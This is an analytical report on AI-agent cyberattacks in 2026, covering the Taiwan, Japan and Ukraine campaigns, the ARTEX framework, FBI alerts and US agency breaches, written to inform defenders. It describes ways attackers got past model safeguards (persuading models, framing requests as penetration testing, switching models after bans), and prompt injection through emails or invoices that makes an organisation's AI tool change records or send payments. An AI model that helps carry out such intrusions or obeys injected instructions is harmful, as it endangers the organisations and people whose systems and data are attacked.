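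Finding more flaws also makes more work for the organisations that install the fixes. If software makers are finding more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as before, as Epoch AI's count for May suggests, the number of urgent updates their customers have to install may rise about as steeply. Attackers can also study each update, so an organisation that takes 43 days to patch could be in more danger after a successful search than before it, at least from flaws that attackers would not have found by themselves. Defenders still have reason to search, because attackers can use the same tools to look for flaws that no one has fixed, but their advantage depends on how fast people install updates.

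Even an alert and expert organisation like CISA can be slow to cancel exposed credentials. *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) describes how a contractor left dozens of the agency's internal passwords and keys in a public GitHub repository for almost six months. The files included administrator credentials for three government cloud servers. CISA acknowledged the warning quickly in May 2026 but took more than 48 hours to cancel those credentials and many of the other exposed secrets. It blamed the complexity of its systems and their links with partners. Although the files could be found without AI and CISA did not need a vendor to write a fix, the repair still took most of the time that BOD 26-04 allows for the worst flaws.

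For now, the same tools probably help large software companies most, attackers less, and public bodies with old or home-made systems least. The balance could change if AI becomes good at writing and testing fixes for unfamiliar code, or if more agencies move to services that update automatically. Neither would help with equipment that its maker no longer supports. CISA's alert of 30 November advises organisations to consider removing any system they cannot patch promptly.

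Slow patching also remains a problem with flaws that AI did not help discover. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that CISA added six flaws to its catalogue on 26 August. One affected Citrix NetScaler, a device for managing network traffic and remote access, and Citrix had published a fix on 30 June. A 60-day patching deadline counted from that date would not yet have passed when CISA confirmed the attacks. Two of the other five flaws dated from 2015.

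## Attacks described as autonomous: Taiwan, Japan and Ukraine, August to October 2026

Faster patching helps only against flaws that have a published fix. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems largely through mistakes that no software update would have fixed, such as passwords that anyone could work out from an employee's number. When the Israeli security company Dream described the operation on 12 August, many reports called it the first autonomous attack on a government. In October other security companies described campaigns against Japan and Ukraine in which attackers ran dozens of agents.

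"Autonomous" can mean anything from an agent that retries a failed login to a system that picks its own victims. A claim that an attack was autonomous is easier to test by asking who chose the targets, who approved the steps, who corrected failures and who used the stolen data.

### What Dream found in Taiwan

Dream came across an online archive while tracking attackers more generally, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware (2026). The archive held 1,395 files from the operation, about 160 megabytes. Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times, which first reported the findings, identified it as Taiwan.

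The attackers built their system from two free programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, which let a language model carry out long tasks. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the system launched 12 waves of attacks in about four days, with up to eight agents working at once. These agents may all have used the same model, although TechRadar's *World first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) describes them as eight AI models. Dream could not identify the model.

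The agents began at a single government portal, in an operation that Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) dates to 1–4 July. The portal used single sign-on, which lets people reach many systems with one login. Single sign-on services publish technical details so that other websites can connect to them, and the agents used these details to map 21 connected systems. They also found the public manual for the national login service and reviewed its sample code, but this produced no working attack.

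The successful attacks relied on simpler mistakes. Some live systems still had developer-only functions open. One database of users required no login, and one interface accepted login tokens without checking that they were genuine. Some passwords followed a pattern based on employee numbers, and a link between login systems required no second proof of identity. The agents took over 85 accounts, automatically solving the puzzles meant to keep programs out.

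They also copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that these came from Taiwan's justice ministry. That is far fewer than the hundreds of millions of records in the Mexican case, but a list of justice ministry staff could be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

Accounts differ on what happened at other organisations. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. But Dream's own post, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, describes the agents as "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses, along with government suppliers and an email system. Reuters also reports only a scan of the nuclear agency. There is no good reason to count the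 agency or the energy companies as breached, because scanning a system does not mean breaking into it.

Files from the attackers' own workspace are good evidence, but outsiders cannot check them, because Dream declined to share the data with Reuters. TechRadar adds that Dream published no indicators of compromise and contradicted itself on whether the agents had installed a backdoor or were stopped by a login check. The claim that the attackers had lasting access to a government web application is therefore weaker than the claims about accounts and records. Dream also has a commercial interest in alarming governments, because it works with them on their defences.

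### What Taiwan's government confirmed

*China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs at first declined to confirm specifics. On 13 August, the ministry said that overseas attackers had targeted government agencies in July, combining manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw. It did not name the affected agencies but said they had finished dealing with the attacks.

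Tenable writes that the ministry confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack, and presents Dream's figures as part of that confirmation. The ministry's statement, as Reuters and others reported it, included neither that description nor the figures. The ministry confirmed that agents took part, but its phrase "hybrid approach" suggests a larger human role than Dream's account does.

*資通安全網路月報* (2026), the monthly security bulletin of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports in its edition for July that attackers used open-source agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes, against government websites. In one case they broke into a cloud service and data leaked. Elsewhere they exploited existing weaknesses in individual sites, including SQL injection, a programming mistake that lets an outsider send commands to a database.

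The bulletin probably covers the operation Dream found, because the tools and month match. But Lagonsin's list of weaknesses from Dream's research does not include SQL injection. The ministry may have been describing several attacks, or parts of this one that left no trace in the archive.

The bulletin also counts 145 incident reports from agencies in July, including 62 from exercises. The total was well below that of a year earlier, so the month would have looked quiet to a government that tracked only the number of incidents.

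Accounts differ on who noticed the intrusion first. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Dream did, while the ministry credits its own monitoring unit. Dream says it notified the victims through national emergency response channels, but neither side has said whether this prompted the alerts that Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing on 20 July. If Tenable's dates are right, the agents had finished 16 days before the first alert.

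The evidence suggests but does not prove that the attacker was Chinese. The operator's internal messages were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, whereas the stolen data was in the traditional script used in Taiwan. Dream did not link the operation to a state or a known group, and the ministry did not mention China. Tenable thinks the attacker was most likely a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic hacker, with the state itself a close second. It acknowledges that no second company has confirmed any link to a Chinese state body.

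### How much the agents did in Taiwan

A person almost certainly chose Taiwan's government as the target. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that somebody had to pick the victim and set the objective. The agents then found the 21 systems on their own.

It is less clear who decided to move on to the nuclear agency and the energy companies. Tenable says the agents chose when to enter new sectors, yet it also treats the order of targets as a sign of Chinese intelligence priorities. Both could be true if the operator had given the agents a list of priorities, but then a person made the more important choice.

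Nobody appears to have approved each step. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, by contrast, people authorised each move to a new stage, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* also describes human hackers monitoring the agents. People may have done more than Dream's files show, because an archive generated by agents would not necessarily include what somebody typed elsewhere. That could explain why the ministry, which had evidence from the victims' side, also saw manual work.

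The agents' ability to correct failures is the best-supported part of the claim. They scored possible routes by their chance of success and moved to another when one failed. They also searched public vulnerability databases and security research for methods suited to the systems they were attacking, in steps labelled "Learning Cycles". Separate agents then rechecked each finding before the framework treated it as confirmed. GTG-1002's operators had needed to do that checking themselves because Claude made false reports. If the rechecking worked as well as Dream says, it removed one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved.

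Even so, people set up this self-correction in advance. Dream wrote that such a system must be carefully adjusted to its task, including how its agents coordinate and make decisions. Accounts differ on who got past the models' safeguards. Tenable says in one place that the agents did, but elsewhere quotes Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, as saying that people reportedly did so by persuading the model.

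The fate of the personnel records is unknown, but nothing suggests that the agents had any use for them. Dream's own term, "near-autonomous", fairly describes how the intrusion ran, but "end-to-end" is inaccurate because people worked on it at the start and the finish.

### Japan: one highly automated campaign and two others

On 27 October, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported an analysis by TrendAI, the business security division of the Japanese company Trend Micro. TrendAI had examined three servers that attackers had left exposed, which held their tools, target lists, logs and results. It found no evidence that the same people ran all three servers, and considered them separate from attacks in the region that used the ARTEX framework. No victim in the published account can be identified as a public body.

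The most automated campaign used CyberStrikeAI, the security-testing platform that also appeared in Microsoft's internet provider case. Over a short period in October, it divided the work among 44 agents, covering every stage from the first search for weaknesses to data theft and the final report. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

The platform tested at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. TrendAI called this "validation activity", which means checking whether suspected weaknesses were real, so 19 is not a count of successful break-ins. The use of 44 agents is weak evidence that the platform acted independently, since a person can direct many specialised agents or let a single agent run alone. The uniform reports are more informative because they suggest that the operator could repeat the process on a new victim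 with very little effort, though somebody presumably read the reports and decided which victims to pursue.

In the second campaign, which lasted 24 days in August and September, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and to build tools faster. One aim was to obtain computing capacity for AI cheaply by breaking into other people's AI services. The attacker also entered a mapping server that still had its default password and took land-ownership records, commercial records and email. The land records are not enough to count the victim as a public body, because surveyors and property companies keep such records as well as governments.

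The third attacker used AI only to write scripts and tools. This experienced operator ran at least six campaigns from January to October, mostly against exposed network devices. All three cases could be described as "AI attacks on Japan", but the third attacker could probably have carried out its attacks without AI.

### Ukraine: automated scanning and manual attacks

The CyberXero campaign also became public because an attacker left a working directory open to the internet. SOCRadar found it and attributed the activity to a Russian-speaking initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks to sell the access. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that the attacker used Claude Code with 51 specialised agents, and a second AI system to help prepare malicious programs.

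SOCRadar describes two operations running at the same time. One was a global, automated search for vulnerable online shops and websites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program. In one run, it scanned 4,708 targets and gained access to the administration pages of 429, about one in eleven. It then planted 32 web shells in 61 seconds.

The other operation targeted Ukrainian energy companies and utilities, including a heating provider in Kharkiv. SOCRadar calls this part "curated" and "manual", meaning that a person selected the targets and did much of the work. The attacker thus relied on automation to attack low-value, interchangeable websites and worked by hand on the most important victims.

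The 628,000 records concerned Ukrainian individuals and came from four Ukrainian organisations. The published account does not name these organisations, so none can safely be counted as a public body. Kharkiv's heating provider may well be publicly owned, but The Hacker News mentions it as a target, not as a source of the stolen records. The article also does not make clear which of the two operations took the records. Claude Code was used in the wider campaign, but that does not establish that agents stole them.

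### Whether Taiwan was the first autonomous attack

The published evidence gives these answers for each campaign:

| Campaign | Who chose the targets | Who approved the steps | Who corrected failures | Who used the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A person chose the government; agents found systems within it | Apparently nobody, for most steps | Mostly the agents | Unknown |
| Japan, 44 agents | Unclear | Unclear; the platform ran a repeatable process | Unclear | No confirmed theft reported |
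| Japan, human-led | A person | A person | A person, with AI help | Unknown |
| Japan, AI for tools only | A person | A person | A person | Unknown |
| Ukraine, automated | A scanner, within a person's criteria | Apparently nobody during a run | Unclear | Probably the broker or buyers |
| Ukraine, manual | A person | A person | Probably a person, with AI help | Probably the broker or buyers |

No campaign was autonomous by all four measures. In Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, overstates the autonomy of the July operation when he calls it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. It is more defensible to call it the first publicly documented case in which agents reportedly took a government intrusion from mapping the network to stealing data without approval at each step.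 That claim depends on one company's unpublished files.

Parts of this had happened before, though not necessarily to governments. On 29 July TrendAI (2026) reported that an AI agent had independently carried out reconnaissance and lateral movement inside a target's network. A day later Unit 42 described a different operator whose Hermes agent searched for other known flaws after an attack failed and chose more valuable ones. Tenable notes that this operator carried out the confirmed thefts by hand, so the most harmful stage of that case was less automated.

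"First" also means the first to become public. Dream, TrendAI, SOCRadar and Unit 42 all learned what the agents had done because someone left files or servers exposed. A more careful operator might have done the same thing earlier without being discovered.

### Why the answer matters to a defender

When AI agents don't need approval for each step, defenders lose the time that a human operator's pauses would have given them. Planting 32 web shells took 61 seconds in the CyberXero campaign, too little time for staff to discuss a response. Agencies therefore need some automatic responses, such as locking an account after a burst of failed logins or cutting off a server that starts scanning its neighbours. These will sometimes lock out legitimate users, which is a serious drawback for a public service.

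Blocking one attack is less reassuring when an agent can correct its own failures. In Taiwan, the framework moved to another route when one closed. Staff who see a failed attack should check the connected systems at once, including the less important ones. The ministry warned that agents can use backup and test systems to reach other systems, and these are often not watched closely.

Whether a person or an agent chose the target matters much less to a defender. A password based on an employee number is equally weak against both, and the systems in Taiwan would have needed the same repairs in either case: unpredictable passwords, a second proof of identity, and login checks on every database and interface. TrendAI made a similar point about Japan, where "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although agents can now try thousands of them at once.

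Dream drew a gloomier conclusion, that "the cost of running a competent attack has collapsed" while the cost of defence has not. But Dream also remarked on how much careful work the framework needed, which suggests that the first such attack was still fairly expensive. Later ones should be cheaper because an operator can reuse the framework. On 4 November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

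Exaggerating how autonomous an attack was can also mislead a victim about when it is over, because the people behind it keep what the agents stole. Taiwan's agencies had to replace the credentials for 85 accounts, and any staff named in the stolen files may receive convincing fraudulent messages for years.

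## The open tools ARTEX and Cairn, July to December 2026

The attackers who broke into Taiwanese government systems had to assemble and adjust their own framework. In the same month, July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published a finished one, ARTEX, on the code-sharing website GitHub. The developer offered it for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets somebody attack its systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. By August, according to the FBI, criminals and other attackers were using ARTEX against organisations that had not given permission.

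### Publication, withdrawal and copies

ARTEX attracted an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, in its first ten weeks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. On 8 October he withdrew the code and posted a statement saying that malicious actors had abused the tool and denying responsibility for their crimes.

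The withdrawal came too late to limit the spread. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, roughly ten times the estimate for the original. Users had also made more than 6,900 forks (copies that anyone can develop separately). The FBI lists archived copies, versions in other languages and a commercial product called ARTEX PRO. The Hacker News counts a program with almost the same name among the renamed forks, so the paid version may not come from the original developer.

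The timing doesn't prove that the withdrawal attracted the new users. News that attackers had used ARTEX against South Korean banks broke in the same week, and that publicity alone could have attracted most of them.

Cairn is a similar framework that was already online before June, when ARTEX had not yet been released. The Hacker News groups the two with CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. All five run on the attacker's own server, so victims will not find the framework on their machines. Cairn has far fewer visible installations than ARTEX, and most published case descriptions of abuse concern ARTEX.

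### A framework without a model

ARTEX divides the user's goal among specialised agents, each of which sends requests to an outside model. The agents add the machines and weaknesses they find to a shared map of the target, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*. An agent trying to break into one server can therefore use what another agent found elsewhere.

The FBI names Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that users can connect. It says DeepSeek's Flash models are popular because they are capable enough, cheap, and lack visible safeguards when a request is presented as penetration testing. ARTEX is itself presented as a penetration-testing tool, so attackers who use it have little need to invent a pretext.

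An AI provider's refusals, monitoring and bans work less well against a framework that accepts any model. The GTG-1002 spies had built their system around Claude, so a ban took away an important component, whereas an ARTEX user who loses access to Claude can enter another model's details and continue. Safeguards still matter because they may push attackers towards weaker models, but the cheap models have evidently been good enough for many intrusions.

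Some attackers use stolen API keys to access the AI model behind ARTEX, so cost does not limit how many agents they run. Greig reports that Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to search for keys, then using the stolen keys to power the search for more.

Because ARTEX's code is public, providers can study the instructions it sends to models and look for them in their own traffic, an advantage they lacked against private frameworks. Such a filter would catch careless users, including lawful testers, until somebody rewrote the instructions in a new fork.

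GitHub could also remove the copies it hosts. The English translation was still there on 24 November, although Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had been publishing warnings about ARTEX for a month. Removing the copies would make the code harder for newcomers to get, but people who had already downloaded it would keep it, and so would legitimate testers.

### Who used ARTEX

Microsoft has published the most about the attackers. Its *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, covers Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that has been stealing data since 2021. In early November, Microsoft published *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), about Storm-3358, a criminal group that had begun using ARTEX in October.

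By 25 November the list had grown to six. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) adds Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Sleet" for groups it links to North Korea and "Typhoon" for groups it links to China. These groups were already capable attackers, and the company wrote that they used ARTEX to speed up "existing workflows" for exploring networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

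In *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, Google's threat intelligence group and its incident response company, Mandiant, called intrusions with ARTEX and similar frameworks a "new paradigm". In September, Google had written that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompting to agents. Its update of 16 November was titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". According to DiMolfetta's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026), the same research covered an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation in which the attackers used an AI hacking tool.

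ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group it calls Vapor Panda. Microsoft counted hundreds of targets over an overlapping period for a group it calls Storm-0940. Security companies use their own names for attackers and see different parts of the internet, so adding the two totals could count some victims twice.

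### ConnectWise and its customers

Storm-0940's best-known attack shows how agents can use one supplier to approach thousands of organisations. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, firms that run computer systems for customers without enough technical staff. Its Cloud Backup service copied data from those customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, which required permanent access to each customer's tenant, that customer's separate part of Microsoft's cloud.

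Between 10 and 14 October, the attackers' servers also tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations, according to Antipov (2026), in *Трёх часов хватило до захвата облака. Microsoft раскрыла операцию Storm-0940*. All of the more than 151,000 attempts failed. Antipov gives a peak rate of 2,900 attempts a minute for these attempts, whereas Coker and Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, link that rate to the attack on ConnectWise's customers. Antipov's version is more convincing because it includes dates, the number of accounts and the total number of attempts.

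The attackers did succeed in taking over the identities of several ConnectWise applications. An application signs in with its own key, so they needed neither a user's password nor someone to approve the login on a phone. They then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants that trusted those applications. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October, found the unauthorised access two days later and took Cloud Backup and two related services offline.

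The number of tenants that the attackers entered is not public. Microsoft found that in several of them the attackers had explored the user directory, added their own keys or changed administrators' roles. These keys can keep working after a customer disconnects ConnectWise, so disconnecting it may not remove the intruder. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone read or stole data. ConnectWise reported no sign that the attackers had reached the backup archives.

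On 13 November, the FBI stated that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. It then corrected this wording, and the text that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried six days later refers instead to "attempted sign-ins". Anyone who relied on the first version would have counted every attempt as a breach.

Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that Storm-0940 breached public bodies and other organisations after September, but he does not name the public bodies. Small public bodies are probably the most exposed to an attack through a supplier, because a town without technical staff has to trust an outside firm with its administrator accounts.

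### The FBI's two notices

The FBI's notice of 13 November is a FLASH, a type of alert that gives organisations technical details for finding an attacker. It lists government alongside finance, defence, energy, healthcare, telecommunications and four other sectors. It gives the number of people affected for only one theft, in which South Korean financial institutions lost personal information on about 67,000 people.

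The FBI also reported that AI agents had used exposed cloud credentials to change the systems an organisation uses to distribute its iPhone apps. Whoever controls such a system may be able to reach everyone who installs the app, which would be serious for a tax authority or health service with its own app.

The finding that ARTEX does best against neglected systems fits the way agents work. A human team with a week will usually start with the main website and may never get to an old supplier portal. Agents can check both with little extra effort. If an agency has concentrated its security budget on its most visible services, its other systems may therefore matter more than before.

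The FBI does not say in how many intrusions endpoint protection blocked the agents' lateral movement. In the ConnectWise case, endpoint protection on employees' computers could not have stopped the attackers, because they added keys to applications inside Microsoft's cloud.

The FBI widened its warning on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. Since at least October, attackers had used AI against organisations in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named no agencies or attackers and announced no arrests. CISA's account of the breaches in federal agencies is separate from this warning.

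The December notice is more useful for recognising an agent at work. The signs include very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in file names or in the label that a program sends when it contacts a website. It may also create several accounts within seconds.

An attacker can easily change a name. The FBI found labels containing words such as "authorized", presumably meant to make an attack look like a permitted test. The notice also lists about 100 internet addresses, but warns that many may since have passed to innocent users. The Hacker News cites an analysis by the security company ReversingLabs of 184 copies of ARTEX from 11 forks, in which agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. Searching old logs for the listed addresses is still worthwhile, but blocking them is unlikely to stop the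 next attack.

### The source of the three-hour figure

The most quoted figure about ARTEX is its time to privileged access, under three hours. The FBI credits this figure to an outside source, which it also cites for the ConnectWise numbers. That source is almost certainly Microsoft's report of 21 October, the earliest known source for the figure.

Microsoft was well placed to measure the time because it runs the cloud service that the attackers entered and can read the sign-in records. But the figure comes from an unstated number of intrusions, probably all by one group, out of hundreds of organisations that it targeted. Greig writes of "multiple instances", Antipov writes of several confirmed episodes, and Coker writes that the group "often" needed less than three hours.

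Microsoft acknowledged that most of that targeting failed. Some successful intrusions took three hours, but that figure is neither an average nor a forecast of how long an agency has to respond. Microsoft measured from the first activity it could connect to the target, so the figure also leaves out any preparation the company could not see.

### What the counts of consoles measure

Many operators leave ARTEX's console, where they enter goals and read results, open to the internet. All versions show the same icon in the browser tab, so a company that scans the internet can easily find these consoles.

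Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that Censys, which specialises in internet scans, found 1,465 exposed installations. In early November, the FBI put the number at over 1,600. Greig attributes that figure to Censys too, so Censys may have updated its count. Check Point separately reported 1,608 live panels.

The much larger total of 8,427 comes from research that the security company Intezer published and The Hacker News summarised. That total counts every console seen between 1 June and 24 November, including thousands that had already disappeared. The roughly 4,200 consoles online during the last week of that period are a fairer comparison with the FBI's figure. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

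These numbers don't show how many attackers use ARTEX, and they also miss hidden consoles. Intezer's researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to another server was counted twice. Such double counting is likely because the typical console was reachable for only eight days. Many consoles belong to researchers studying ARTEX or to red teams, the specialists whom organisations employ to attack their own systems. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that Censys found other malicious tools alongside at least a tenth of the installations it examined. This suggests that at least a tenth were meant for hostile use, though a red team could also own such tools.

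The number of consoles also has little to do with the harm done, because a single group can use one or two to attack hundreds of organisations.

The dates support this. About 90 per cent of the 8,427 consoles first appeared after 8 October. By then, attackers had robbed the South Korean institutions, and Storm-0940 had been active for several weeks. If attacks had risen in proportion to consoles, serious breaches would have increased about tenfold by late November, but nothing published so far indicates an increase of that size. Some victims may not have noticed yet, but curiosity is a simpler explanation for most of the new installations.

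### Comparison with earlier attacks

ARTEX intrusions were fast, but they are hard to compare with earlier attacks because each measurement starts and stops at a different point. The Record reports that Microsoft saw Storm-1175, a ransomware group known for exploiting newly disclosed flaws, encrypt a victim's whole network within a day of getting in. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites Mandiant's figures on how quickly criminals who break into a network hand their access to another group.

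| Attack | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 with ARTEX, 2026 | First targeting | Privileged access | Under 3 hours in some cases |
| GTG-1002 with Claude, 2025 | Start of scanning | Working exploit | 1 to 4 hours in one example |
| Storm-1175, 2026 | First entry | Full encryption | Under 24 hours |
| Criminal hand-overs, 2022 | First entry | Access passes to another group | Median over 8 hours |
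| Criminal hand-overs, 2025 | First entry | Access passes to another group | Median 22 seconds |

The hand-over time fell from eight hours to 22 seconds, the sharpest change in the table, because criminals began installing the next group's software before the sale, which made the hand-over automatic. AI did not cause this fall, and attackers were already getting faster through better organisation. Three hours is still impressive because it includes finding a way in, which the Storm-1175 and hand-over measurements leave out.

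Agents also shorten the preparation. One criminal used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours, according to Google research described by CyberInsider. By comparison, the attacker in Mexico spent part of November preparing before the first intrusion in late December.

The number of targets has grown more clearly than the speed of attacks. GTG-1002 went after roughly 30 organisations and the Mexican attacker reached nine public bodies, while Storm-0940 targeted hundreds. Scripts have guessed passwords at thousands of organisations for years, but once a script finds a working password, a person has to explore the network. Agents can begin exploring many networks at once, and Microsoft reported that Storm-0940 obtained lasting privileged access at "many organizations in a brief time".

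The evidence that ARTEX reduces the skill attackers need is weaker. The FBI writes that it lets people with very little expertise run complex attacks, and Amazon believes that small groups can now manage several campaigns at once. Both claims are plausible, but nearly all the users Microsoft has named are established groups, two of them already well known enough to have the "Typhoon" label. Investigators may find familiar attackers easier to recognise than new ones. Until somebody documents a serious ARTEX breach by a beginner, Monterrey remains a better example of AI making up for a lack of skill. An attacker there who knew nothing about industrial systems came close to reaching one with Claude's help.

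ARTEX makes attacks easier to detect. A spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network for years would normally avoid 151,000 failed logins, and the FBI expects the traffic to set off alarms. The attackers accept a greater risk of discovery so that they can attack more targets faster. If one victim in ten reacts in time, a group with hundreds of targets can accept that loss.

However, attackers may be harder to notice once they are inside. Adding a new key to a trusted application looks much like ordinary administration. In its December notice, the FBI warns that attackers increasingly take over the accounts and tokens that programs use, instead of installing malicious software. An agency that ignores a conspicuous attack because it appears to have failed could therefore miss that the attackers also got in.

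The published ARTEX intrusions also seem shallower than the Mexican one, in which the attacker mapped 305 internal servers and installed a program for looking up taxpayers. In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft confirmed changes to accounts in several tenants, but not what the attackers did with them. In some other intrusions, the agents catalogued a network but failed to reach its central servers. This may reflect the limits of the agents or the victims' better defences. It may also be temporary, because Storm-0940 mainly aims to steal data, and a group that has added its own keys can return later to steal it by hand.

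### Whether the techniques have changed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) shares CISA's view that agentic frameworks add speed and scale but no new techniques. Microsoft's descriptions support this view. Storm-0940 guessed common passwords, attacked exposed applications and abused a supplier's access, all of which attackers did long before ARTEX existed. Its 151,000 failed logins show that guessing common passwords faster does not work against decent passwords.

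Google uses the phrase "new paradigm" for intrusions at "machine speed", which is compatible with the agencies' view if the pace is what is new. Microsoft similarly points out that agents work through nights, weekends and holidays, and can try several ways in at once.

A better argument against the official view is that, according to the FBI's December notice, attackers with AI rapidly combine several minor configuration mistakes into a route to administrator rights. Each mistake is familiar, and a good human tester could have found the same route with enough time. Few had the time, so organisations learned to leave minor problems for later. If agents now find these routes routinely, a weakness that was harmless in practice can become dangerous without any new technique. The FBI therefore advises organisations to fix the mistakes that lie on a path to important systems, instead of working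 down a list sorted by severity.

The FBI also describes a new technique, which became possible only when organisations let language models read incoming text and act on it. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, invoice or request from the public that cause the organisation's own AI tool to change a record or send a payment. The FBI says attackers can do this but gives no case, and the technique does not require ARTEX. But a benefits office that lets an AI tool read applications and update its files is exposed to an attack that older guidance would not have covered.

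The strongest challenge to the view of CISA and NCSC-UK would be an agent that found an unknown flaw and used it against a real victim. One suspected case, at universities in Asia, is still unconfirmed. Without it, the evidence mostly supports their view of the techniques. Their view is less helpful for setting priorities, because old supplier portals and forgotten keys deserve more urgent attention when agents can test all of them in an afternoon.

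## Breaches of US federal agencies, October to December 2026

The FBI's November notice on ARTEX listed government among the sectors under attack but named no American agency. On 4 December, The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used the tool to break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. According to the Indian news agency IANS's summary of the story, *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), none of the three agencies had publicly confirmed by that evening who was responsible.

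Officials have tied ARTEX to only three breaches. Other federal computers failed or came under attack that autumn, but reports of five more breaches contain no evidence of AI use, and officials attribute most of the November outages to technical faults. News reports tend to list all the incidents together, which can make AI seem responsible for every one.

### The CIA's open-source intelligence system

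The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's spy agencies, use the breached system to analyse open-source intelligence, material anyone can obtain or buy, such as news reports, satellite images and commercial data. According to *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), the two organisations discovered the breach, and the Times first reported it on 24 November. How they discovered it and how long the hackers had been inside the system are not public.

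The Times wrote that the breach had exposed some unclassified information. A source told Starks that the hackers had caused a disruption but had not reached classified networks, that the exposure was limited, and that no other systems were at risk. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person who said the disruption was over. According to Pavithran's *US agency breaches raise alarm*, a US official gave the Associated Press much the same account. The three reports agree, but their sources are unnamed and may be the same one or two people.

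The Jerusalem Post's page *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carries a Reuters story with a headline that refers to "classified CIA, FBI systems". "Classified" is almost certainly a mistake, since the story itself calls the networks only "sensitive". Reuters said it could not verify the Times report.

Unclassified information can still be useful to a spy. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the value was in seeing how the CIA and ODNI used the public material. A list of analysts' searches would show which subjects American intelligence agencies care about and which they have overlooked. The reports do not establish whether the hackers obtained such a list.

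It is also unclear how many agencies the breach affected. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) cites a report by The Record that hackers hit at least two other spy agencies the same day. Those agencies may have used the same system. The press can easily report a single break-in to a shared system as breaches of several agencies, so it is safer to count this as one breach.

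### The FBI's crime database

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is a database through which American police forces share records on wanted and missing people, people under protection orders, stolen property and criminal histories. *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) reports that officers routinely check it during traffic stops.

The attack took place on Thursday 19 November, according to sources cited in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). CNN reported it the next evening. On 24 November the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed that an investigation was under way but would not say who was responsible or what they had taken (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*).

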